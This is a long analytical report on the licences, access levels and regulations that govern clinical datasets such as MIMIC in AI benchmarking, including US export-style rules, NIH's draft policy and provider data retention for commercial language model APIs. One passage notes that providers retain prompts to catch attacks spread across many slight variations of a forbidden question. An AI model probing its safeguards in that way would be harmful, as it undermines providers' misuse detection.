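| To keep the data secure | Theft, lost laptops, unprotected servers | Someone traces a leak back to the user |
| To report promptly anything that might identify someone | Known identifiers staying in the files | Another user reports the same item, and evidence shows that the first had seen it |
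| To use the data only for lawful scientific research | Use in insurance, advertising or snooping | A product's documentation mentions the data |
| To complete training and keep the certificate current | Users who do not know the rules | PhysioNet checks the certificate |
| To state a general purpose when applying (agreement only) | Applications with no stated research aim | The user's publications are about something else |
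| To put the code behind published results in an open repository | Results that nobody can check | Readers look for the code and find none |

The last term lets either side end the agreement at any time, but the user's duties continue, so someone who withdraws still may not look for patients' names. MIT can stop further downloads by ending an agreement, but neither document requires the user to delete the files they already have when an agreement ends. Nor does either document give MIT a right to inspect a user's computer or set a penalty for a breach.

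The promises about training and code are the easiest to check, but they matter least to patients. A user can try to identify a patient by comparing a discharge summary with newspaper reports without anyone else knowing.

The ban on identification also hinders research into how well the records are protected. It makes no exception for such tests, so a study that tried to identify real MIMIC patients would need separate permission. Sweeney's complaint that few people look for weaknesses applies here too, because the clause deters honest investigators more than people who already intend to break the rules.

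The duty to share code can lead users to leak patient data. Research folders often contain extracts from the data alongside the scripts, and a hurried user may upload both.

### Open licences and Stanford's terms

PhysioNet also offers less restrictive licences. One open option, the Creative Commons Attribution licence, lets anyone copy, change, sell or republish the files as long as they credit the source. Users make no promise to avoid identifying patients or to report any names they find. The publisher cannot revoke the licence for people who follow its terms. It suits data that the hospital would be willing to give to anyone.

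PhysioNet's restricted licence is stricter than open access but less strict than credentialed access. Users make the same promises about identification, sharing, security and research use as for credentialed access, but they do not have to complete training. The strictest option is contributor review, under which the supplier of the data must also approve the user's project plan.

Stanford modelled its terms on PhysioNet's. The three datasets cover 25,991 patients between them:

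- EHRSHOT contains coded records for testing predictions, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days.
- INSPECT pairs 23,248 CT scans with the radiologists' conclusions.
- MedAlign contains 46,252 clinical notes from 275 patients.

Researchers apply through Redivis, a data-sharing platform. They sign a data use agreement and a separate agreement on rules of behaviour, and provide a training certificate. Stanford HAI differs from PhysioNet mainly in offering the data for non-commercial use only. PhysioNet's clause requires the data to be used for scientific research, which a company can also do.

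There is a good case for strict terms on MedAlign in particular, because it has about 168 notes per patient. Someone who knows a little about a patient has many more chances of recognising them in that many notes than in one summary.

The Stanford team wrote in February 2025 that sharing such data on platforms like Hugging Face was not feasible. But Hugging Face can also hold data under controlled access. The files of one Stanford dataset there stay locked until the user provides a training certificate, which is checked the same way as on PhysioNet.

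### How the terms pass to derived datasets

Neither the licence nor the agreement mentions derived datasets. In PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), the MIMIC team advises sharing them under the source's agreement. Under the firmer submission rules, the new dataset may not have a looser licence or access level than the source allows, its title must show where it came from, and the authors must link it to the source. A dataset that uses the MIMIC name must also include "Ext", for "extracted" or "extended".

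PhysioNet can enforce these rules on its own site by refusing a submission. An author who publishes elsewhere is bound only by the original promise not to share access. That promise clearly covers a file of copied notes, but whether it covers a set of new questions is open to argument.

PhysAssistBench follows the rule closely for its patient data. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) built it from MIMIC-IV records to test how well a model assists a doctor. In each of 324 sessions, the model handles four linked requests by searching the record, questioning a simulated patient or both. The session files inherit the PhysioNet licence, and only people with an active MIMIC-IV agreement may have them. The code is under the Apache licence, which lets anyone reuse it. The team also prohibits using the sessions to train the models under test and deploying the benchmark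 in real clinical work, which are conditions that MIMIC lacks. Anyone who builds on the benchmark must respect PhysioNet's access conditions.

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-R1*, did the same with a much larger collection. Their benchmark, EHR-Bench, has about 21,000 test cases across 42 tasks, such as choosing the next test or predicting a return to hospital. They submitted it to PhysioNet together with EHR-Ins, a training set of about 3.8 million cases from other MIMIC-IV patients. When the paper appeared, both were still under review, although the code was already public. The team reports that its own model beat GPT-4o by more than 30 points on the benchmark. While a dataset is under review, other researchers can check such a result on the same cases only if the public code rebuilds them exactly.

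Some teams avoid the problem by publishing instructions instead of records. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) promises scripts with which approved users can rebuild its test files from the original databases, and its public demonstration runs on a small, openly licensed sample of MIMIC-IV. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) likewise provides code and database queries but no patient data. Scripts work well for tests that software can extract from tables, but they cannot recreate a question that a physician wrote, and they may select different patients if the user has a different version of the source database.

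Other papers set licence terms that are difficult to reconcile with those of the source data. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a diagnosis benchmark built from MIMIC-IV, plans to release its materials "under the MIT License for non-commercial academic research purposes". The MIT License expressly allows people to sell copies, which conflicts with the non-commercial restriction. If the materials include patients' cases, the licence is also far looser than PhysioNet permits.

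Licences for medical AI datasets are often missing or contradictory. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) reports that 16% of the competition tasks it examined used public data with no identifiable licence. Other datasets had different licences on different pages, or a Creative Commons licence with extra restrictions that contradicted it.

A dataset built from two sources has to satisfy the licence terms of both. Stanford's planned FactEHR benchmark uses notes from MIMIC and MedAlign, so it has to comply with MedAlign's ban on commercial use.

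### Are questions and answers restricted data?

The licence protects "PhysioNet restricted data" without defining the phrase. It cannot mean everything computed from the records, because users are expected to publish results under the same licence. It must cover more than exact copies, or a user could paraphrase every note and post the collection. PhysioNet's 2024 advice covers "any derived datasets or models", and in PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), the ban on sharing access also covers derivatives. Neither explains when a text becomes a derivative.

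A workable test is whether a reader could learn something about one patient from the text.

| Material | What it reveals about one patient | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores | Nothing, unless the group is tiny | Open release |
| Code and general instructions to the model | Nothing, if they contain no examples from notes | Open release |
| Questions | Often a diagnosis, drug or operation | Same terms as the notes |
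| Reference answers | Usually a medical fact | Same terms as the notes |
| Model outputs | The same facts, sometimes with quotations | Same terms as the notes |
| Trained models | Possibly passages the model has memorised | Same terms as the notes |

Authors differ most over model outputs. Du and colleagues release their model outputs and scores openly because they "contain no patient-level data". That is true of the scores but doubtful for the outputs. One session begins with a doctor asking why the patient was admitted, and the doctor later asks whether the patient takes tacrolimus, a drug used after organ transplants, as prescribed. A correct answer to the first question has to state a fact from that patient's record. The questions, which the paper prints, already disclose part of the case.

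A model's output can contain a condensed version of a patient's record. For their training data, Liao and colleagues told GPT-4o to begin each explanation by listing the relevant events from the patient's history with their times. Publishing those explanations would disclose those events.

A full set of answers about one patient can add up to a medical history, even if one de-identified fact is very unlikely to expose anyone. Releasing outputs openly would let outsiders check the grading, but researchers who already have access to MIMIC could check it just as well from a controlled copy. PhysioNet uses the same credentialed agreement to distribute the notes and the questions that Lehman and colleagues collected from medical experts.

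Researchers are more often cautious with trained models. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) distributes its model only through PhysioNet, under the MIMIC licence, and forbids users to upload it to public sites. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) withholds its models trained on MIMIC because they might reproduce text from patients' records.

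### When a conference or journal wants open data

Many conferences and journals expect authors to share their data so that readers can check the research. MIMIC users, however, agree not to share access with anyone, including reviewers. An author who attaches test files built from MIMIC to a submission breaks that agreement, but reviewers cannot examine the benchmark without those files.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, normally expects people to be able to get the data in its dataset track without a personal request to the authors. In the early 2020s, its guidance made an exception for ethically sensitive data, allowing credentialed access if the procedure was well established, open to a wide public, quick and likely to last for years. It named PhysioNet as a good example. PhysioNet may no longer be quick enough, as it warned in June 2026 of significant delays in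 approving applicants.

Once authors have submitted a dataset, PhysioNet gives them a temporary private link for their paper's reviewers. Authors still need to plan for PhysioNet's six-week review, because a conference will not move its deadline. PhysioNet expects most machine learning models to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference before it fully reviews them, so it will not publish these models in time for a venue that requires the finished model when the paper is submitted.

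Journals commonly accept a statement that explains why the data are restricted and how to request them. A study of brain signals in depression, *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, includes an unusually detailed one. Researchers at recognised institutions send the authors a short proposal, and the ethics board of Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai decides whether to approve it. The authors expect to acknowledge requests within two weeks and grant access in about six to eight weeks. Successful applicants must sign an agreement that includes authorship requirements.

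Such a statement meets the journal's requirements, but it is a weaker arrangement than a repository because the authors receive the requests themselves, and they may change jobs or dislike the applicant's conclusions. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) used both arrangements. Its Boston cases come from the MIMIC-CDM benchmark on PhysioNet, so anyone with MIMIC access can obtain them and use the team's scripts to divide them in the same way. To obtain the cases from a Chinese military hospital, a reader must write to the authors, get the hospital's approval and sign an agreement, so other researchers will probably check the results on those cases much less.

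### When someone finds an identifier after release

If a user notices a patient's real surname in a published note, the licence requires them to report its exact location to PhysioNet promptly. PhysioNet can then block the file, search for the same mistake elsewhere and publish a corrected version.

Publishing a new version of a dataset does not by itself remove the old one. PhysioNet normally keeps earlier versions so that researchers can repeat past work. Version 2.1 of MIMIC-IV by Johnson and colleagues, from 2022, still has its own page with a link to the latest release. This is the right policy when the error is a wrong laboratory unit, but if a surname was left in the data, someone has to take down the old file as well, even though researchers will then be unable to repeat some published results exactly.

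The name may also have spread to benchmarks that quote the note. Authors must link derived projects to their parent projects, so PhysioNet can trace the benchmarks on its own site. Since October 2026 it has also listed the papers that cite each dataset, but it warns that these lists may omit papers that use a dataset without citing it. Both methods could miss a benchmark posted elsewhere under another name.

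Controlled access helps most when a released file has to be deleted, because the repository knows who signed the agreement and can ask them to delete it. With open release, the repository may not know who has a copy. Even with a list of users, it cannot confirm that they have deleted the file, and an honest user may forget a backup, a spreadsheet made from the notes or a model trained on them.

Copies that reach the public web are even harder to control, because the people who find them there have signed no agreement. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million British volunteers, has had to ask GitHub to remove files. *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub* counts 110 takedown notices aimed at 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers. The notices rely on copyright law, and UK Biobank apparently uses them as a last resort, when it cannot identify the person who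 posted the data. Copyright is poorly suited to protecting patients, because it covers creative work and not facts such as blood pressure readings.

Sites that publish without review can also be slow to act. Kaggle, where anyone can post a dataset, removed a collection of supposed stroke patients' faces months after critics had flagged it, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). The images included film stars and people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial weakness, and researchers had already trained software on them. Some came from a Canadian dental journal and appeared to show a child. One of the critics told Retraction Watch that the child's consent to appear in the article was given without this use in mind. Kaggle said it removed the collection over intellectual property.

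People may go on using a dataset after its publisher withdraws it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) looked at 42 datasets and found that some machine learning systems still relied on withdrawn ones, though their number was falling. People could still find withdrawn datasets through leftover files.

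## Who is allowed to download the records

Nobody can be sure of recovering a file once a user has downloaded it, so the most useful check on users comes before their first download. PhysioNet has four levels of access.

| Level | What a person must do first | What PhysioNet then knows about them |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Restricted | Open an account and sign an agreement | The name and email address they gave |
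| Credentialed | Pass an identity check, complete training and sign an agreement | Who they are, where they work and who vouches for them |
| Contributor review | Also get the data supplier's approval for a project plan | What they intend to do |

PhysioNet does not distribute some data because they are too revealing. For Bridge2AI-Voice, a collection of voice recordings linked to health information, it provides only measurements computed from the sound. According to PhysioNet, researchers who want the recordings themselves need approval from the project's own access committee and from their institution.

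### One application, step by step

Suppose a doctoral student in Lyon wants to test a model on MIMIC's discharge summaries. She opens a PhysioNet account and applies for credentialed access, giving her name, university and reason for wanting the data. PhysioNet advises applicants to use an institutional or educational email address as their main one. This address is good evidence that the university gave her an email account, but it does not show what she does there, and she may leave while she still has the files.

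The applicant also names a reference, normally her supervisor, whom PhysioNet contacts. A reply confirms that someone knows and will vouch for her. But a busy supervisor may reply without asking what she plans to do with the data, and the data use agreement binds only her.

She meets the training requirement by taking an online course in research ethics and privacy from CITI, a provider that many US universities use. She must upload the full report, not just the certificate. The report lists the modules and her scores, so a reviewer can see that she took the right course. The reviewer cannot tell from it whether she will follow the rules or knows how to secure a server.

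Finally, the researcher signs the agreement for the notes. Her signature makes later misuse a breach of contract and identifies a person PhysioNet can pursue, but it doesn't verify anything.

No step examines the project closely. At the credentialed level, a researcher states a general purpose, and once PhysioNet has approved her, she can sign the agreements for other credentialed datasets without having her identity checked again. She can also create an access token, a string of characters that lets a scheduled program download files for her. PhysioNet can see which account downloaded a file but not who was using the account. Anyone who copied the token could probably use it, and users may leave a token in the code they promise to publish.

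### The queue

A person must review each application, and PhysioNet is short of staff. On 18 June 2026 it warned that staffing changes in its research group would probably cause "significant delays". Staff handle applications in the order they arrive, including urgent ones. PhysioNet did not say in the notice how many people were waiting or how long they should expect to wait, and by 21 November it had not announced in its news items that the backlog had cleared. Its total of 250,000 registered users doesn't show how many people are waiting, because registering is much easier than getting credentials.

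Delays in approving access favour established groups. A laboratory whose members already have credentials can test a new model on a MIMIC benchmark the day the model comes out, while a newcomer who doubts the published score may wait months to check it.

### The Data Security Program

Since 2025, an applicant's location has mattered as well as their credentials. PhysioNet might refuse a student working in Shanghai, for example, even if her application was strong.

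The reason is a set of federal rules that the Justice Department's *Data Security* describes as "effectively export controls" on Americans' sensitive data. The department fears that foreign governments could use such data for espionage and surveillance, and to develop AI and military capabilities. The rules name six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. They also apply to "covered persons", broadly the people and companies under those countries' jurisdiction, ownership, control or direction.

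According to guidance from the University of Rochester, a covered person counts as a US person while in the United States, unless the government has designated them individually, and becomes a covered person again on leaving. An institution that brought someone into the country just to give them the data could be illegally evading the rules.

The rules apply only to bulk data. *The US AI health data collision* (Sherman, 2026) lists the thresholds as 10,000 people for health data, 1,000 for biometric identifiers and 100 for human genomic data. Each threshold applies to the total number of Americans whose data one party transfers over 12 months, in one transaction or several.

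The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025) covers data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". A hospital that de-identifies a dataset so that HIPAA no longer applies can therefore still be barred from licensing it to a company in Beijing.

MIMIC-IV covers 364,627 patients, about 36 times the health threshold of 10,000. Most benchmarks made from it are far below the threshold. EHRNoteQA, for example, covers 962 patients. A benchmark this small may therefore fall outside rules that cover MIMIC-IV, although the user's promise not to share access still applies.

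The rules prohibit "data brokerage", which means selling data, licensing access to them or transferring them commercially in a similar way to someone who did not collect them. They allow some other transactions if the US party follows federal security requirements. For example, a hospital that hired a Chinese company to label 20,000 patients' records for a benchmark would have to stop the company from seeing the regulated data in usable form.

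The Justice Department's Data Security Program took effect on 8 April 2025, but the department held off full enforcement until 8 July. Duties such as audits followed in October. The University of Illinois Chicago's *U.S. Department of Justice Data Security Program* lists a civil penalty of up to $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Sherman reports that the enforcement team has lost most of its staff, but the government has ten years to bring a case.

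### PhysioNet's block and NIH's ban

On 15 July 2025, PhysioNet announced in *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* that it was blocking certain controlled-access datasets for people connecting from the listed countries, people affiliated with institutions there, and covered persons. The announcement does not name the datasets. PhysioNet added that it was meeting legal obligations and not judging anyone's work.

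It is debatable whether the law required this. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that the Justice Department, when it announced the final rule, said a US researcher could share data with a colleague in a listed country if no sale, licence of access or similar commercial deal was involved. PhysioNet charges nothing, but it does license access. The rule also exempts work under federal grants, and the Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a grant-funded research database that people pay a small annual fee to use. PhysioNet has federal funding, but a federal grant may not have paid for every dataset it hosts. Caution is understandable because the penalties are large and the rule's boundaries are unclear.

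The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had already gone further. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in the same six countries from NIH's controlled-access repositories from 4 April 2025. The ban applies to datasets of any size, whether or not payment is involved. The University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions* warns researchers that the ban is separate from the Justice Department's rule. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending projects already under way.

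PhysioNet probably falls outside that ban. The NIH (2025) standards for its repositories include only those where requests are reviewed by federal employees or by a partner system that uses them, whereas PhysioNet's applications go to its own research group at MIT. The standards cover security, data submission and public transparency, and took effect in stages between September 2025 and February 2026.

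### NIH's draft policy

A broader proposal would cover PhysioNet and most other places where NIH-funded researchers share data about people. In December 2025 NIH (2025) published a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy that lists 11 types of data to protect:

- personal identifiers, precise location, biometric identifiers and personal financial data
- genomic, epigenomic, proteomic and transcriptomic data, which describe a person's genes, chemical changes that affect how genes work, proteins and gene activity
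- personal health data and individual-level clinical trial data
- images of the face or head

The definition of personal health data covers diagnoses, treatment, test results, vital signs and prescriptions, which is nearly everything in a hospital record. It makes no exception for de-identified records.

At a minimum, a repository outside NIH's own system would have to review requests before granting access, authenticate the people who make them, restrict sharing with the six countries, and follow a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171. The US government wrote that standard for organisations that hold its sensitive but unclassified information. NIH states that a repository does not qualify if it requires only registration or offers only non-binding guidance on how to use the data.

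PhysioNet's open level would plainly fail the draft's conditions. Its restricted level would probably fail too, because it has a binding agreement but no review of the person beforehand. Credentialed access comes closer, but PhysioNet reviews each person once rather than reviewing every dataset request, and NIH would have to decide whether that is enough. The security standard could be the hardest condition to meet, because credentialed users keep MIMIC on their own machines and the draft expects institutions to protect the listed data "throughout the data lifecycle".

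The draft is not yet policy. The comment period closed on 18 March 2026, and in late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the proposals as under consideration.

### Records used under a waiver

The draft allows researchers to share the listed data openly if federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises it. They may also do so if people have given informed consent that explicitly states that their data will be shared openly without controls, and the institution has found that the risk is very low.

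Patients whose records researchers used under a waiver never gave consent, including to open sharing. The hospital could hardly ask them now, since the board granted the waiver on the grounds that asking was impracticable. Every new NIH-funded dataset made this way would therefore need controlled access, even if the team had thoroughly removed the identifiers, unless a law or treaty applied. Records from patients who had signed a general authorisation for research, like those at the Mayo Clinic, would not qualify for open sharing either unless the form mentioned it.

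The draft policy would change little for clinical notes, because MIMIC's notes are already under controlled access, but it could affect signals much more. PhysioNet's original 48 heart recordings could stay open, because the draft does not require controls on data already shared when the policy takes effect. But an ECG is a test result, so an NIH-funded team that built a similar collection from hospital records under a waiver could not post the collection for anyone to download.

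The draft also covers data derived from human data. This probably includes benchmark questions about one patient's stay, which some authors now post openly. Average scores would be safer to post, because NIH has said it may issue guidance listing summary results among the data that typically need no controls. Neither the draft nor the guidance would bind a team without NIH support, but a team working from MIMIC would still have to follow MIMIC's data use agreement.

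### What the commenters wanted

NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses. Many commenters support protecting participants but object to the draft's breadth or cost.

One of the clearest endorsements comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington national security research group. It argues that NIH's databases let Chinese scientists advance their work far more cheaply than they could at home, and that China's biotechnology industry is inseparable from its military. It wants one uniform policy for genomic data, to close security gaps that it says Chinese state-aligned groups have exploited and to cut researchers' compliance costs. Its argument is mainly about genomic data, and it gives no example of anyone exploiting clinical notes.

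Kayte Spector-Bagdady of the University of Michigan supports the draft because central repositories with their own analysis tools could help researchers at poorer institutions who cannot store huge files. Spector-Bagdady also suggests that a finding that data are de-identified should expire, after which someone would reassess the risk of re-identification against current technology. Some experts already set expiry dates, and this change would make them the norm for NIH-funded data.

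The universities and researchers quoted here complain most often about the security standard. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human-data access policy* (2026), the team behind a large study of adolescent brain development estimates that compliance could cost each institution hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. The team also argues that the draft policy would cover nearly all NIH-funded research on people, whatever the risk of identifying them. MIT Libraries, part of the university that runs PhysioNet, would rather institutions vet people and organisations well than apply one technical standard everywhere. San Diego State University asks NIH to confirm that a university could secure one research environment instead of its whole campus.

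Some objections are about losing open data that are already in use. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center runs cBioPortal, an open collection of cancer data with more than 38,000 users a month. It warns that if the policy covers de-identified data, the portal would have to close in its current form. It proposes leaving de-identified data open and controlling access to identifiable data, while San Diego State suggests three tiers based on risk. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) also wants rules based on risk instead of fixed data types, and asks NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled systems.

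Tiers would fit the evidence better than a list of data types, because a table of blood pressures and a set of 168 notes about one patient carry very different risks. But someone would have to assign each dataset to a tier, and researchers who want their work widely used have a reason to choose the lowest. Brain scans, for example, could be hard to assign. Neuroimaging researchers told The Transmitter that scans are safe to share once software has removed the face, but in the Mayo Clinic's test, face recognition still matched some of the altered scans to the right photograph.

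Two comments raise legal problems that matter particularly for hospital records. Eric Rosenthal and Barbara Evans point out that much research on hospital records is exempt from the Common Rule because HIPAA regulates it, so HIPAA also governs later sharing. They argue that many of NIH's older repositories were not set up to enforce HIPAA, and that a hospital cannot lawfully give them HIPAA-protected data. This is a serious obstacle for limited data sets, which keep real dates, but not for records that meet HIPAA's de-identification standard. In a separate comment, Evans doubts that the draft complies with the Justice Department's program and warns that hospitals could be liable if a repository passes their data on unlawfully.

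An anonymous commenter had already withdrawn consent for research use of their medical records in response to the proposal. They feared that other agencies, including the Justice Department, would be able to access health data in federal repositories. The draft does not require every dataset to move to a federal repository, but the comment shows that patients may worry about their own government as much as a foreign one.

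### Security and international testing

Advocates of open data tend to understate the case for treating foreign governments differently. The attacker in New York University's simulation needed a detailed list of named patients, which a stranger would struggle to get but a state might not. In 2019, US prosecutors charged members of a hacking group in China over the theft of data on nearly 79 million people from the insurer Anthem. De-identification gives less protection against an attacker with files like those, so it is reasonable for the Justice Department to count de-identified records.

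However, blocking downloads is a weak defence for datasets that have already been released. Researchers in the listed countries could apply for MIMIC for years before July 2025, and the block does not retrieve their copies. Someone determined to get the current version could hide their location or ask a contact elsewhere. MIMIC's false dates would already make its records harder to match to stolen files. The restrictions should do more good for large unreleased collections, especially genomic ones.

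The drawbacks of restricting access are easier to document. Researchers in mainland China lost access to SEER, a US cancer database, in April 2025. Fierce Biotech cites a count of 1,566 papers that they published using it between 1999 and August 2020, including 459 in 2019. The count shows how much work depended on one American source, though not how valuable that work was.

The loss to AI testing is uneven. Americans can still download Chinese models with open weights and run them on MIMIC, as researchers have done with Qwen. Groups in China that lack a copy of MIMIC cannot check American results on the same records, or test one system on patients from both countries. *Emulating Clinician Cognition*, the study that combined Boston cases with cases from a Chinese military hospital, shows why people disagree about access. A doctor would consider it a useful test of whether a system works on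 different populations, but a security official would object to American patient data being used in a project with military ties.

China has many large hospitals, and one of the X-ray studies drew on 27 of them. Researchers in Cuba or Venezuela are less likely to have a comparable collection of records in their own country. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' argument is almost entirely about China, so it gives little reason to exclude Cuban or Venezuelan researchers.

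## Using restricted records with commercial language models

A researcher with full credentials to use MIMIC may still be unable to test GPT, Claude and Gemini, the models people most want tested, on its records. These models run on computers owned by their makers or by large cloud companies, so testing one on a discharge summary requires sending the summary to one of those companies. But everyone who downloads MIMIC has promised not to share access with anyone.

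Researchers can avoid the problem by downloading a model with open weights and running it on the machine that holds the notes, but the largest open models need more hardware than many laboratories have. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, 2026) built a benchmark from 2,428 de-identified cases from family doctors and tested 16 models on 485 of them. They ran the smaller open models on four 48-gigabyte graphics cards, but used the makers' online services for the commercial models and three large open ones (DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax).

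### What happens to a prompt

A prompt is the text that a user sends to a model. In a test built from patient records, it usually contains a question and the note. The researcher's program sends the prompt through an API, which lets one program use another company's service. The note can then go through six stages.

| Stage | What can happen to the note | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | The company's servers receive it, perhaps in another country | The service contract and the region chosen for the account |
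| Logging | The company keeps a copy in case it needs to investigate misuse | The retention terms, and any exemption the company has approved |
| Caching | The company keeps a processed form of the text so that it can answer faster next time | The cache settings, if the customer can change them |
| Storage by a feature | Uploaded files or saved conversations stay on the server | Which features the researcher uses |
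| Abuse review | Software, and sometimes an employee, reads prompts that look suspicious | The monitoring terms, and any opt-out from human review |
| Training | The company uses the text to improve later models | The data-use terms |

Training is the easiest of these to rule out, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all say they do not train models on data from these business services without the customer's permission.

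Logging takes more effort to avoid. OpenAI keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default. Some customers can get zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of the text after answering, but OpenAI has to approve them first. Zero data retention also doesn't cover some features, including two that a benchmark author might well choose: OpenAI's batch service, which handles many requests at once, and its tool for running evaluations. Both keep data until the user deletes it.

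Caching helps when a benchmark asks several questions about the same note. OpenAI may keep encrypted cache data for up to 24 hours, and lists this among the limits of its zero-retention option. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a similar 24-hour cache, which can spill from memory onto disk. It is on by default, but customers can turn it off with one command.

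On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, software looks for signs of misuse, and authorised employees may read the prompts it flags. Approved customers can turn off human review and storage for abuse monitoring, though automated checks may continue. They can then check the "ContentLogging" setting in their account, which is "false" when this storage is off. The setting is Microsoft's own report of what its servers do, but a researcher can save a copy as evidence.

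### PhysioNet's two sets of advice

PhysioNet has twice published guidance on using restricted records with commercial language models. The first, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), came out a month after GPT-4. The second, from September 2025, is considerably stricter.

| | April 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to third parties through APIs | Banned | Banned |
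| Commercial services | Suggests Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude | Endorses none |
| Retention by the provider | No general rule | Zero retention required |
| Human review | Opt-out required on Azure | Researchers should verify that there is none |
| Models on the researcher's own machines | No mention | Strongly recommended |

In 2023, PhysioNet listed services that researchers could use. Since 2025, researchers have had to check each provider's terms themselves, and keep checking them, because the terms may change without notice. PhysioNet warns that a service advertised as "zero data retention" may still fall short because of internal logging or caching. It says that it cannot verify providers' practices, and tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they cannot fully verify themselves.

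The 2023 list is out of date. PhysioNet suggested Claude because Anthropic did not train on prompts by default and its staff did not routinely read them. But since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts to its most capable models for at least 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this applies to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on every platform that offers them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. A researcher who chose Amazon's Bedrock from the 2023 list and sent restricted records to Fable 5.2 through it would normally break the 2025 rule.

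Anthropic keeps the prompts to detect misuse. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden question. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and a log records each time they do. These precautions are sensible, but PhysioNet's rule makes no exception for them.

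Customers objected to the policy, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to back away from it in September. For a limited time, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for "their own internal business applications", but it is unclear whether a public benchmark would count. Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Customers who qualify can still use older Claude models with zero retention.

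Amazon and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of where the text goes. *Data retention*, a page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, states that Bedrock shares Fable 5 prompts with Anthropic. Anthropic states that the retained data stay with Amazon. One page may be out of date, but a researcher who has to verify a provider's practices cannot tell which. The safest course on Bedrock is to set the account to zero retention, because Amazon then blocks requests to any model that requires data retention.

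### A ban with conditions attached

PhysioNet's 2025 guidance first states that the data use agreement prohibits sending data to third parties through APIs, but then lists what researchers should check if they use "Cloud Services or APIs". The list suggests that the ban has exceptions.

"Sharing access" most naturally means letting someone else keep or read the data. A service that does neither is more like a rented computer, which universities already use to store research data. Published studies generally rely on some version of this reading.

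The guidance still leaves researchers at risk of breaching the agreement, because it is only a notice on PhysioNet's website and the agreement contains no exception for zero-retention services. Compliance also depends on whether the company deleted the text, which the researcher cannot inspect. It is also unclear whether "zero" retention allows brief caching. An encrypted copy that disappears within a day adds little risk for patients, yet PhysioNet mentions caching as a reason to distrust a provider's claims. PhysioNet could clarify the rules by writing the exception into the agreement and stating how long a cache may last. PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) listed no newer guidance on language models as of 21 November.

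### What a business associate agreement adds

Many researchers who use restricted records with commercial language models cite a business associate agreement (BAA). HIPAA requires a hospital to sign one before an outside company handles protected health information on its behalf. The company must safeguard the information, use it only as the contract allows, and report breaches. *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (Holland & Hart, 2026) advises health care providers to confirm that they have signed a BAA for the specific product tier and environment they are using. A hospital's contract for one version of a chatbot does not cover a doctor's personal account.

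A hospital needs a business associate agreement (BAA) to test a commercial model on its own identifiable records. A BAA matters much less for MIMIC, because the limits on using it come from the user's agreement with MIT's laboratory, not from HIPAA. A BAA between the researcher's university and the AI company cannot release the researcher from that agreement.

The two contracts can also differ on whether the provider may keep the data. OpenAI lets some customers with a BAA process protected health information "even if data is retained". HIPAA can allow that, but PhysioNet does not. In their EHRNote-ChatQA work, Kim and colleagues used HIPAA-compliant services on Azure and Vertex AI whenever they sent MIMIC text to commercial models, and said this made them compliant with MIMIC's terms. HIPAA compliance alone is not enough to meet those terms, because a compliant service may still keep the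 notes.

For *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), a team from the University of Illinois Chicago used Azure under the university's business associate agreement (BAA) and applied separately for modified monitoring, which switches off human review.

### NIH's stricter rule for genomic data

NIH is more explicit about the human genomic data in its controlled-access repositories. Its notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) states that putting such data into a public generative AI tool, for example through a prompt, violates the user's agreement. The notice does not list any settings that would make a public tool acceptable.

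NIH also restricts models trained on the data. It treats a generative model and its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, as derived from the data. Approved users may train a generative model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the model when the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project to keep it longer. PhysioNet, by contrast, distributes models trained on MIMIC to credentialed users.

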